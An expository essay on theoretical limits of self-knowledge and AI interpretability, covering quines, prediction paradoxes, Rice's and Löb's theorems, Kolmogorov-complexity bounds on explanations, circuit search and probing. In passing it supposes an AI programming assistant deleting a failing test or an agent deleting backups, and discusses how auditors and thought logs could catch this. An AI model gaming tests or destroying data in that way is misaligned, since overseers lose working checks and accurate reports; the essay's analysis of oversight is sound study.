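A *quine* is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after W. V. O. Quine, the philosopher who gave the rabbit example. Putting a program's text in quotation marks after a "print" command doesn't produce a quine, because the quoted text would also have to include the command and the quotation marks, which starts the regress again.

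The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Here is a version in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. In the programming language Python, the same idea takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template called `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. So the output is `s = ` followed by the template in quotation marks, then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which is the whole program. The template contains a gap and enough information to fill it, rather than a copy of itself.

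Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick works very generally. According to his recursion theorem, for any computable procedure Q that takes a program's text and an input x, there is a program p that gives the same result on x as Q gives on p's own text and x:

p(x) = Q(p, x)

For example, Q might count the letters in a program's text and multiply the total by x. The theorem then guarantees that some program multiplies any input x by the number of letters in its own text. In effect, a programmer can write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text. The regress argument therefore doesn't rule out an agent having a complete description of its own program.

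### What the text leaves out

A program's text stays the same while it runs, but the contents of the machine's memory change. A quine's output doesn't show which line the machine has reached or what is in its memory. Similarly, explaining why the pollen network labelled this photograph "oak" would require its activations as well as its code and weights.

A program can look up any chosen part of its memory. It can also save a snapshot of the whole memory and examine it later, but by then the snapshot is out of date. Keeping a complete and current record in one part of the memory is harder. Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 6 of them for the record. The whole memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 2⁶ = 64, so each record corresponds to an average of 16 states of the machine. Adding bits to the record doesn't solve the problem as long as any bits outside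 it can vary independently.

Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system is deterministic. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case, some states of the whole system must look the same from inside because the observer has fewer independent ways to vary than the whole system does. In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), Svozil adds that an observer inside a system has to interact with whatever it inspects, which alters both.

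A second observer may be able to tell apart two states that the first cannot. But *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out that the second observer also cannot tell apart some of its own states.

Svozil also argues that a system can't express all of its own properties. Suppose a machine has 8 possible states. A property, such as "the first switch is on", is defined by the states in which it holds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties but only 8 states with which to express them.

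These results rule out self-transparency in the strictest sense, which requires an agent to know everything about its present physical state. But they don't show that the missing information matters, since the states an observer can't tell apart might differ only in the position of one air molecule. Breuer's result concerns only present states, so it leaves open how much an agent could learn about its past ones.

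### Knowing the program without knowing the outcome

A system can have a complete description of itself without knowing what it will do. A chess program might contain its own source code and still have to work through a position to find out which move it will make. The only problem there is that the calculation takes time, but in other cases no amount of calculation would help.

Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that can correctly determine any program's output from its text. We can refute this claim by writing a program called Contrary. The recursion theorem lets Contrary use its own text, and the program works as follows.

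1. It gives the predictor its own text and asks whether Contrary will output 0 or 1.
2. If the predictor answers 0, Contrary outputs 1.
3. If the predictor answers 1, Contrary outputs 0.

The predictor is wrong whichever answer it gives. If it never answers, Contrary waits forever and the predictor has also failed. So no predictor can be right about all the programs it predicts if those programs can access its answers. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

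The predictor fails even though it has enough information. Suppose it always answers 0 when it can't find a consistent answer. Anyone who knows this can predict that Contrary will output 1. The predictor could compute this too, and even store the correct prediction somewhere that Contrary can't read. But it can't give 1 as its answer, because Contrary would then output 0.

The argument depends on how the program uses the prediction. A program that always follows the prediction would make every prediction come true. Most people neither always follow nor always defy predictions about themselves, since they ignore some and resent others.

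### Popper, MacKay and the silent observer

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor could fully predict its own future, even in a world governed by classical physics. As Izolda Takács notes, he derived this from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof. Gödel had shown that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this sort about its own information, and concluded that it couldn't make this prediction. But a computer built to answer all such questions with an error message could easily predict that response.

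Popper also argued that a predictor couldn't have enough information about itself, partly because it would have to describe its own describing. This argument seems better, and it is close to Breuer's.

The brain scientist Donald MacKay was more interested in the difference between an agent and an onlooker. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1959) imagined a "super-scientist" who could observe everything in a man's brain and calculate what the man would do next. Would the scientist know the truth about the man's decision before the man made it?

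MacKay started with an easier case, a prediction of how fast the man will breathe. Reading the prediction may excite him and make him breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this. For example, suppose reading a prediction of p breaths a minute makes him take 12 + p/4 breaths a minute. If the scientist predicts 16, the man will take 12 + 16/4 = 16, as predicted.

A problem arises when the scientist describes the part of the man's brain that would take in the description. If the man believed the description, his brain would change and the description would no longer be accurate. MacKay concluded that such a description can be valid for the scientist as long as he keeps it to himself, but that the man would be wrong to believe it. The man should instead believe that he has a decision to make, and that it won't be made unless he makes it.

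A member of the audience, Major C. W. Hume, proposed a way around this. Suppose a man is so stubborn that he will choose prunes if someone tells him he is going to choose porridge. The scientist could tell him "porridge" and secretly write down "prunes". MacKay replied that the scientist couldn't claim the man ought to believe what he had been told. And if the scientist had shown him the real prediction, it might have stopped being reliable. Hume's trick works only because the man doesn't see the correct prediction.

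MacKay went further and said that such a prediction isn't really true, because anyone would be right to believe a true statement. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he wrote that some statements about an agent have a different truth-value for the agent and for onlookers. He contrasted them with eclipse predictions, which anyone who accepts the theory and the data must accept. MacKay's conclusion seems mistaken. If the scientist seals "prunes" in an envelope and the man chooses prunes, then even though the man couldn't have relied on the prediction at breakfast, he can open the envelope at lunchtime and agree that it was true.

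MacKay also seems too quick to say that the scientist could never allow for the effect of his description on the man who reads it. If the scientist describes the man's brain as it will be *after* he reads the description, one version might turn out to be correct, as with the breathing. Such a version may not exist, but MacKay doesn't show that it can't. In any case, a prediction that leaves out the details of the man's brain will often still come true after he reads it. Someone who has porridge every morning will probably have it today even if a scientist tells him he will.

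MacKay's argument still leaves an asymmetry between an agent and an outsider. An outsider who keeps a prediction secret may be correct, even though the agent could not have correctly accepted the same prediction beforehand. MacKay thought that only persons have beliefs, so he didn't think the argument applied to computers. But the example of Contrary requires only a program that receives an answer and reverses it, whether or not the program has beliefs.

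Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret isn't always enough to make it succeed. He imagined a "contrapredictive" person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can calculate whatever follows from it. This person can work out the prediction without hearing it and then do something else. A predictor who realises this can't rationally make any prediction, even a secret one.

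Scriven's scenario requires the person being predicted to finish the predictor's calculation before he acts, but her calculation has to include his. If each simulates the other step by step, neither will finish. Scriven also allowed that the predictor can succeed if she has information the person doesn't know about. A contrary agent can reverse only a prediction that it hears or can work out, so Takács goes too far in concluding from the paradox that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in principle.

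An observer of an AI model usually has an advantage over Scriven's predictor. She can first run a copy with the same inputs and random numbers, and learn what the original will do without having to understand why.

### What halting, Rice and Löb forbid

Three theorems often come up in discussions of whether systems can be understood completely. Each forbids something quite specific.

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that the *halting problem* has no general solution, which means that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof is similar to the argument about Contrary. Given any supposed method, we can write a program that applies the method to itself, runs forever if the method predicts that it will stop, and stops if the method predicts that it won't. The method therefore fails on this program. We can still work out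 whether some particular programs stop. For example, a program that only prints "hello" does.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose we had a method for telling whether a program ever prints "yes". To find out whether some program X stops, we could write a new program that runs X without displaying its output and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when X stops, so our method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

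Rice's theorem doesn't rule out methods that sometimes return "unknown", or that err on the side of caution. A checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and reject all others, including some that are harmless. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain command.

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Suppose a system T includes basic arithmetic and can therefore make statements about its own proofs. The theorem says that if T proves "if T can prove P, then P is true", then T can also prove P. So T, if it is consistent, can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. That would include proving "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and T could then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. An agent that relied only on proofs in T therefore couldn't certify its own reasoning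 in general. It could still check any particular proof, and someone using a stronger system could prove that T is consistent.

### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help two programs that read each other's code. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will defect.

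In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple example, IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of IsMeBot cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to a program that defects will get only 1, because IsMeBot will defect too. But if one player adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

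It would be better to cooperate with any program that will cooperate in return. But if each program predicts the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever decides.

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a way around this, which they published in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a *proof* that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. It would be consistent for both to cooperate, and also for both to defect because neither finds a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument that they cooperate:

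1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 just by examining FairBot's code. So it proves "if P is provable, then P."
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own. If its formal system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that will defect, so no program can exploit it. But it defects whenever it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so it may defect against some programs that would have cooperated. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because FairBot doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

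The FairBot in this argument can search every possible proof, which no real computer can do. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and used it to show that such programs can also cooperate.

These results show that an agent can learn something important about another agent from its code, even when each agent's choice depends on the other's. But FairBot needs to establish only one fact, and it works best with programs that are easy to prove things about. Access to a large neural network's weights wouldn't normally let anyone prove that the network will cooperate.

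### Do the theorems limit interpretability?

Rice's theorem does not rule out understanding a neural network. A language model chooses its next word fragment by performing a fixed sequence of calculations that always stops. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, researchers could answer any question about what the model does in a single pass by trying every input.

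Checking every possible input is hopeless in practice. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and takes inputs of only 1,000 fragments, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability, and any shortcut depends on finding a much shorter explanation of the network that is still accurate.

The theorems also have little bearing on most of what interpretability researchers want to know. Rice's theorem is about what a program does, and two networks can behave identically while working very differently inside. Researchers can check whether a certain feature was active when the model processed a particular sentence, because that calculation is finished and they can look at its numbers. They may still disagree about what the feature represents.

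Diagonal arguments do apply to a single pass, but this isn't very worrying. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Neither answer can be correct, but an engineer can find out which one the model will give by running a copy first. The same asymmetry affects thought logs. If a log contains a prediction that a programming assistant will delete a failing test, the assistant may do something else after reading it. The people keeping the log may have to hide such predictions from the assistant, or calculate what it will do after reading them.

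Undecidability is a more serious concern for a model that can write and run programs, save notes, and read them later. With unlimited storage and time, such a system could carry out any computation, so there would be no general method for telling whether any given system of this kind will *ever* delete a backup. Chalmers' remark that the halting problem may put some facts out of reach applies here.

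Even so, an auditor doesn't need a method that works for every possible system. She might be able to prove something about the particular system she is auditing, or she can limit her question to its next million steps and run a copy to find the answer. The developer can also remove the system's permission to delete backups, so that she no longer needs to predict whether it will delete them.

None of the theorems prevents an agent from knowing a great deal about itself. A program could contain its own text, save regular snapshots of its memory, and record which inputs affected each decision. It could also make accurate predictions about itself whenever learning the prediction wouldn't change what it did. The shoppers didn't realise that position had affected their choice, but no logical limit prevented them from knowing it.

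## Can an explanation be short and still true to the whole model?

Nobody can check a language model on every possible input, so understanding the whole model requires a description much shorter than the list of its answers, and preferably shorter than the list of its weights. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing, suspected that very complicated machines might have no such description.

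### An object that is its own simplest description

In his 1948 talk *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann considered how to describe exactly what people do when they recognise a triangle. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define. But people also recognise triangles whose sides are curved or have gaps, and triangles that are only a patch of shading, and each addition makes the description longer. Triangles are also a tiny part of the visual likeness people can recognise. Von Neumann thought that the simplest way to define visual likeness might be to list the connections in the visual part of the brain. He said it was "not at all certain" that "a real object might not constitute the simplest description of itself".

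In lectures at the University of Illinois a year later, von Neumann said that simple machines are easier to describe than to build, but the reverse is true for complicated ones. He credited this to a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, couldn't work out which theorem he meant and asked Gödel. Gödel guessed that it was his result that a language can't define truth for its own sentences. By this result, describing what a mechanism does may take more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism itself, but Gödel pointed out that this doesn't mean it takes more symbols. He saw better support in Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. No general method predicts what it will do, so a complete account of its behaviour might have to list every case and never end. Gödel called von Neumann's claim "von Neumann's conjecture", and neither argument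 proves it for a finite object like a brain.

A wiring diagram is a complete description of what a machine does, since anyone with enough patience can use it to work out the machine's response to any input. So the shortest complete description can't be much longer than the diagram, but it's an open question whether it can be much shorter.

### Counting programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A table listing whether each number below a billion is even would have a billion entries, but a one-line program gives the same answers, so K is small. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. No program can calculate K for every function, a limit related to Rice's theorem. In these terms, von Neumann's conjecture is that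 K(f) for a brain or a large network is about as large as its wiring diagram.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses K to measure how simple an explanation is. He treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. The least error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve is

ε(k) = the minimum of error(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

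Rao's *complexity gap theorem* implies that ε(k) is above zero whenever k is below K(f). If an explanation g of at most k bits had no error, it would be the same function as f, so the program for g would also be a program for f. But no program for f is shorter than K(f).

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it doesn't show how large the error has to be. One wrong answer in a trillion would satisfy it. Rao then argues that no regulation can demand unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because an error can be above zero and still be negligible.

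Whether a short explanation can be accurate also depends on which inputs count. Suppose a model answers "no" to every question anyone will ever ask it, but gives a complicated pattern of answers to gibberish. The explanation "It always answers no" is much shorter than the model and never wrong in practice. This is a counterexample to Rao's claim that his result holds for average error even when some inputs never occur.

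Whether a short explanation is true can depend on which inputs it has to cover. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studied a small classifier that reads digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values, and looked for the smallest set of blocks needed to recover all its predictions. Eleven blocks were enough for the 510 distinct images held back for testing, but fifteen were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. So "the classifier ignores five of the blocks" accurately summarises its behaviour on the test images but is false of the classifier as a whole.

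Rao uses functions chosen at random to get a lower limit on the error. A function that takes 10 bits and answers yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, with two possible answers to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. But there are only 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 programs of at most 500 bits, and each computes at most one function. So fewer than one function in 2⁵²³, or about 10¹⁵⁷, has an exact program that short. For almost all of these functions, no explanation can be much shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers.

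Short explanations do little better when they only have to be approximate. A program that always answers "no" is right about half the time, and Rao's calculation shows that for almost all of these functions, no program of up to about 170 bits gets more than three-quarters of the answers right. He states the result for programs of nearly 1,024 bits, but that can't be correct in general, because a program of a little over 800 bits could store 800 of the answers and guess the other 224, getting about 912 right, or 89%. So for a random function, the error shrinks only as the explanation gets closer to a full list of the answers.

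### One neighbourhood at a time

An explanation can be much simpler if it covers only part of what a model does. Suppose a lender's model turns several numbers between 0 and 1 into a score, and two applicants' scores never differ by more than the distance between their inputs. One way to explain the model to within 0.1 is to divide the applicants into cells and give one score for each cell. With Rao's method, 64 cells are enough for a model with two inputs, but the method needs about a trillion for a model with ten. A model that follows a simple formula doesn't need such a table. To explain only the scores of applicants within 0.1 of a particular applicant, that applicant's own score is enough.

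Rao also proves that local explanations are never worse on average than global ones of the same length, since a global explanation also works in every neighbourhood. He claims that local explanations stay short as the neighbourhood grows, but the program in his proof returns the right score for each part of the neighbourhood without storing the scores anywhere. So he has shown that local explanations are much shorter than global ones only for neighbourhoods small enough that a single score is enough.

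A rejected applicant may need only one local explanation, but a regulator who wants to know how the model treats everyone would need many, and together they might be no shorter than the table.

### Short is not the same as clear

The counting argument covers nearly all functions, but it may not apply to the ones networks are trained to compute, because those aren't picked at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that successful networks pick up regularities, so there is good reason to expect K(f) to be smaller than the list of weights. We can't infer how much smaller from this, because a language model may also have memorised millions of unrelated facts, and a complete explanation would have to include them all.

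Even a very small K(f) wouldn't guarantee a usable explanation. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. A program containing the rules of Go, the training procedure and the starting point for the random numbers would in principle reproduce the finished network exactly. This program would be far shorter than the list of the network's weights, but a Go player would learn almost nothing from it about why the network chooses a particular move. Nearly all the effort of understanding the network would remain, which counts against Rao's view that K is the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function.

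Long descriptions can also be easy to use. A national railway timetable may run to a thousand pages, but a passenger needs only one or two to plan a journey. Similarly, if a network's parts do separate jobs and don't interfere with one another, an engineer could understand the part that handles dates without reading the rest.

Another limitation is that K depends only on which function is computed, not on how. Testing whether a number is even by its last digit or by division gives the same K, and by Rao's definition each method would count as a perfect explanation of the other. An interpretability researcher wants to know which method the network uses, and the theorem sets no minimum length for that answer, so "it looks at the last digit" can be both short and faithful.

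### The cost of finding an explanation

A short, clear explanation is useful only once someone has found it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer certain questions about different kinds of model. In one example, a journal's software rejects a paper. Its author might ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted, or for a *sufficient reason*, which is a few features that guarantee rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as having more than ten pages in a tiny font.

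They studied decision diagrams (flow charts of yes/no questions), linear models (which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
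|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs alter it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Neural networks rank worst or joint worst on every question, which fits the common opinion that they are harder to interpret. But finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a flow chart, although a person can easily follow any one decision through it. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not be the right definition of interpretability, which usually depends on what people find understandable.

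These questions treat a model as something that turns inputs into answers. Mechanistic researchers usually look inside it for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they believe produces a certain behaviour. To test a circuit, they fix the activations in the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer, though some more modest versions are tractable.

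One modest goal is to find a circuit that works and has at least one part it can't do without, which Adolfi and colleagues called a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much weaker this requirement is than finding the smallest circuit. In a simplified version of their example, a network takes two inputs, a and b, and should output b. Its parts combine by "exclusive or", so two identical signals cancel out.

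- The circuit {b, a, a} works because the two a's cancel. Removing any single part breaks it, so it looks as small as possible, but removing both a's at once leaves a circuit that still works.
- The circuit {a, a-or-b-but-not-both} also works, and nobody can remove anything from it. But it has two parts, and the circuit {b} would do the same job with one.

Stronger guarantees take more work. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of 10 tests. Finding one from which no single part can be removed can take on the order of a million tests, and {b, a, a} would still meet that standard.

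Hadad and colleagues also improve the tests. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may still fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to search a whole region of inputs for any that make the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If the program proves that there are none, the circuit is faithful everywhere in that region. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by the usual sampling methods, while their own circuits were proven faithful across the region tested.

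This partly answers the hardness results by showing that exact guarantees are possible for some real networks. But each guarantee covers only small regions around chosen inputs, and the experiments didn't include language models. Proving things about a network also tends to get rapidly harder as the network grows.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the networks on which every fast method fails may be very different from the ones people train. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is a hard problem, but delivery firms find good routes every day. Similarly, proving that a model can do without even a single input is hard in general, but Simas could do it for his digit classifier because he knew it was a decision tree. Each branch covers a whole block of possible images, so he could compare branches instead of checking 4.3 billion images. A developer who wants a model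 that others can check therefore has a reason to build in such structure, or at least record it, because an auditor may not be able to recover it later.

### Whether striking behaviour always has a reason

The argument so far has assumed that an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to establish whether one always does. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* begins with a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the reason and expect to find one.

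ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about circuits made of logic gates, which are different from the neural network circuits discussed above. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and is *reversible*, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to. The probability that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits have the property anyway, and the reason can be obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

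The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit and a piece of text that serves as the explanation, and which meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, there is some explanation that V accepts, and its length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
2. For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

V resembles a program that checks mathematical proofs, except that it may accept explanations for a few circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject every such circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe is false. Requiring rejection in only 99% of cases makes the conjecture much weaker.

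ARC's evidence is thin so far. In a comment on the proposal, Eric Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for the property was immediately visible. But small circuits have little room for an obscure reason. Jacob Hilton added that the principle doesn't apply to coincidences we should expect by chance. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no special reason.

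The informal note *refuting NCP* is more sceptical. It predicts that the principle will hold for many roughly compressible systems, but not in general. If that is right, ARC's general conjecture is false, but it might still be true of the networks that matter if training produces compressible ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A counterexample to a stronger version would then show that either the conjecture or the assumption is wrong, so the result could help critics too.

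ARC cares about this because a trained network predicts its training text far better than chance, which would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network. If the principle extends to networks, something in their structure explains this performance, and a computer could check the explanation. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read such explanations. It hopes to use them for tasks like detecting when a model produces a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way, or estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

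So even if the conjecture is true, it does not give us short explanations. It allows an explanation to be as long as a fixed power of the circuit's size, which can be much longer than the circuit. ARC suspects that explanations need only be slightly longer than the circuit, but for a model with a hundred billion weights that is still far more than anyone could read. Von Neumann and ARC could therefore both be right: a network may have no simpler description than itself, even if its behaviour has a checkable reason. The conjecture also does not guarantee that anyone could find the explanation in a reasonable time.

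If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in striking ways for no reason that any checker of this kind could detect. The Alignment Research Center says this might cause it to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and to change direction. It would not prove that trained networks are inexplicable, because training favours structure that works on many inputs and so might never produce the unexplainable circuits.

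### How fast the error falls

The theorems don't establish how quickly the error falls as explanations of a real model get longer, which is what matters most in practice. If a ten-page explanation predicted 99% of a model's behaviour and a hundred pages predicted 99.99%, the gap theorem would hardly matter. If a thousand pages still left a fifth of the behaviour unexplained, and each further page helped only a little, von Neumann's conjecture would look more plausible. Rao's proof that beyond a certain length each extra bit brings no more improvement than the one before doesn't answer this question. The error is zero once an explanation reaches K(f) bits, so the result holds for every function and doesn't describe how the error falls before that point.

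Researchers can't calculate the exact curve because they can't calculate K. They could instead choose a practical measure of length, such as the number of parts in a circuit or words in a written account, find the best explanation they can at each length, and test it on inputs they hadn't used in the search. The error they measured would be only an upper bound on the least possible error, because a better explanation of the same length might exist. If the error stayed high for short explanations, that could mean that the model has no accurate short explanation or that the search was poor. Testing the same search on networks whose structure the researchers had built in themselves would help distinguish these possibilities.

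An explanation can match a model's answers but be wrong about how the model reaches them, so researchers would need to test it with interventions as well as compare answers. To test whether a short explanation is also clear, they could give it to people who haven't seen the model and ask them to predict its behaviour.

An average could still hide the cases people care about most. If a programming assistant deletes a failing test once in every 100,000 tasks, an explanation that never mentions this could be 99.999% accurate. The researchers would need separate curves for rare and dangerous behaviour, using inputs chosen to provoke it.

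## Do interpretability tools show what a model represents?

To explain a network more briefly than by listing its weights, we have to say what some of its internal states represent. Telling an engineer that a part handles dates helps only if that part represents dates. Researchers have several tools for finding such representations, but some seem to find them even in networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

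### Carrying information, using it and getting it wrong

A state in the pollen network might be active for nearly all photographs of oak pollen. If those photographs all have the same scale bar in the corner, the state could represent oak, or the scale bar, or nothing at all. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a state represents X:

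- *Information:* the state carries information about X.
- *Use:* the network uses that information to do its task.
- *Misrepresentation:* the state can be wrong about X.

To make the first criterion exact, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that a state R carries about X as

I(R, X) = H(X) − H(X|R)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at R, and H(X|R) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If X is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, H(X) is 1 bit, and a state that lets us guess X correctly 90% of the time carries at least 0.53 bits about it. Many things meet this criterion. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but the tree doesn't use them to track its age.

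Yetman illustrates the use of information with a map of Toronto. If he can only soak up spilled milk with the map, he isn't using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent them, because nothing he does with it has to do with ink. The same test could help with the pollen network. If the state stays active when someone crops out the scale bar, and still causes the network to answer "oak", then it probably doesn't represent the scale bar.

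Misrepresentation is harder to identify, because information can't be false. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, since a scientist who knew about the prisms could use those states to work out where it is. We call her states mistaken because they guide her hand to the wrong place. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both get warmer in the sun, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating the temperature, so only it can be wrong.

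Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions, which he considers sufficient but perhaps not necessary. He instead includes the condition that using the information lets the system behave robustly, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. A walker who always holds her map upside down will get lost every time, but she still has a map. The third criterion, misrepresentation, still seems worth keeping for interpreting AI systems, since a model's mistakes are among the things an observer most needs to know about.

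### Why accurate probes are cheap

The simplest probes are *linear*, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 labelled training sentences, a linear probe can usually match even random labels, so researchers have to test it on sentences that weren't in its training data.

A probe that passes this test has found information, but that isn't surprising. The model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. A powerful probe might recover the words from the activations and then learn the grammar on its own.

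In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. A probe can do this only by memorising which word has which label. Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one scores 95% on the control task and the other 70%. The second probe's success is better evidence about the model, because that probe is less able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes generally had a wider gap between the two accuracies than larger probes did.

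Control tasks didn't settle how complex a probe should be. Some researchers proposed reporting a probe's complexity along with its accuracy, while others measured how short a description of the labels could be with the probe's help. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the debate was never resolved.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the language model Qwen3.8 27B scored 66.7% at sorting words into three levels of spoken emphasis. The paper uses "represented" to mean only that a linear classifier can recover the information. It adds that the model may have no concept of emphasis and may not be able to use the information when it writes. This definition is clear, but it covers only Harding's first criterion.

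### A board inside an Othello player

A probe is more informative when researchers can also change the activations it reads. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small language model trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model was never given a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could use a probe to determine from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white.

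The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a black disc changed to white. The model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the model uses these activations, because its behaviour changed as one would expect if they stood for the board. The model was also, in a sense, misrepresenting the game, since it was now choosing moves for a board that didn't match it.

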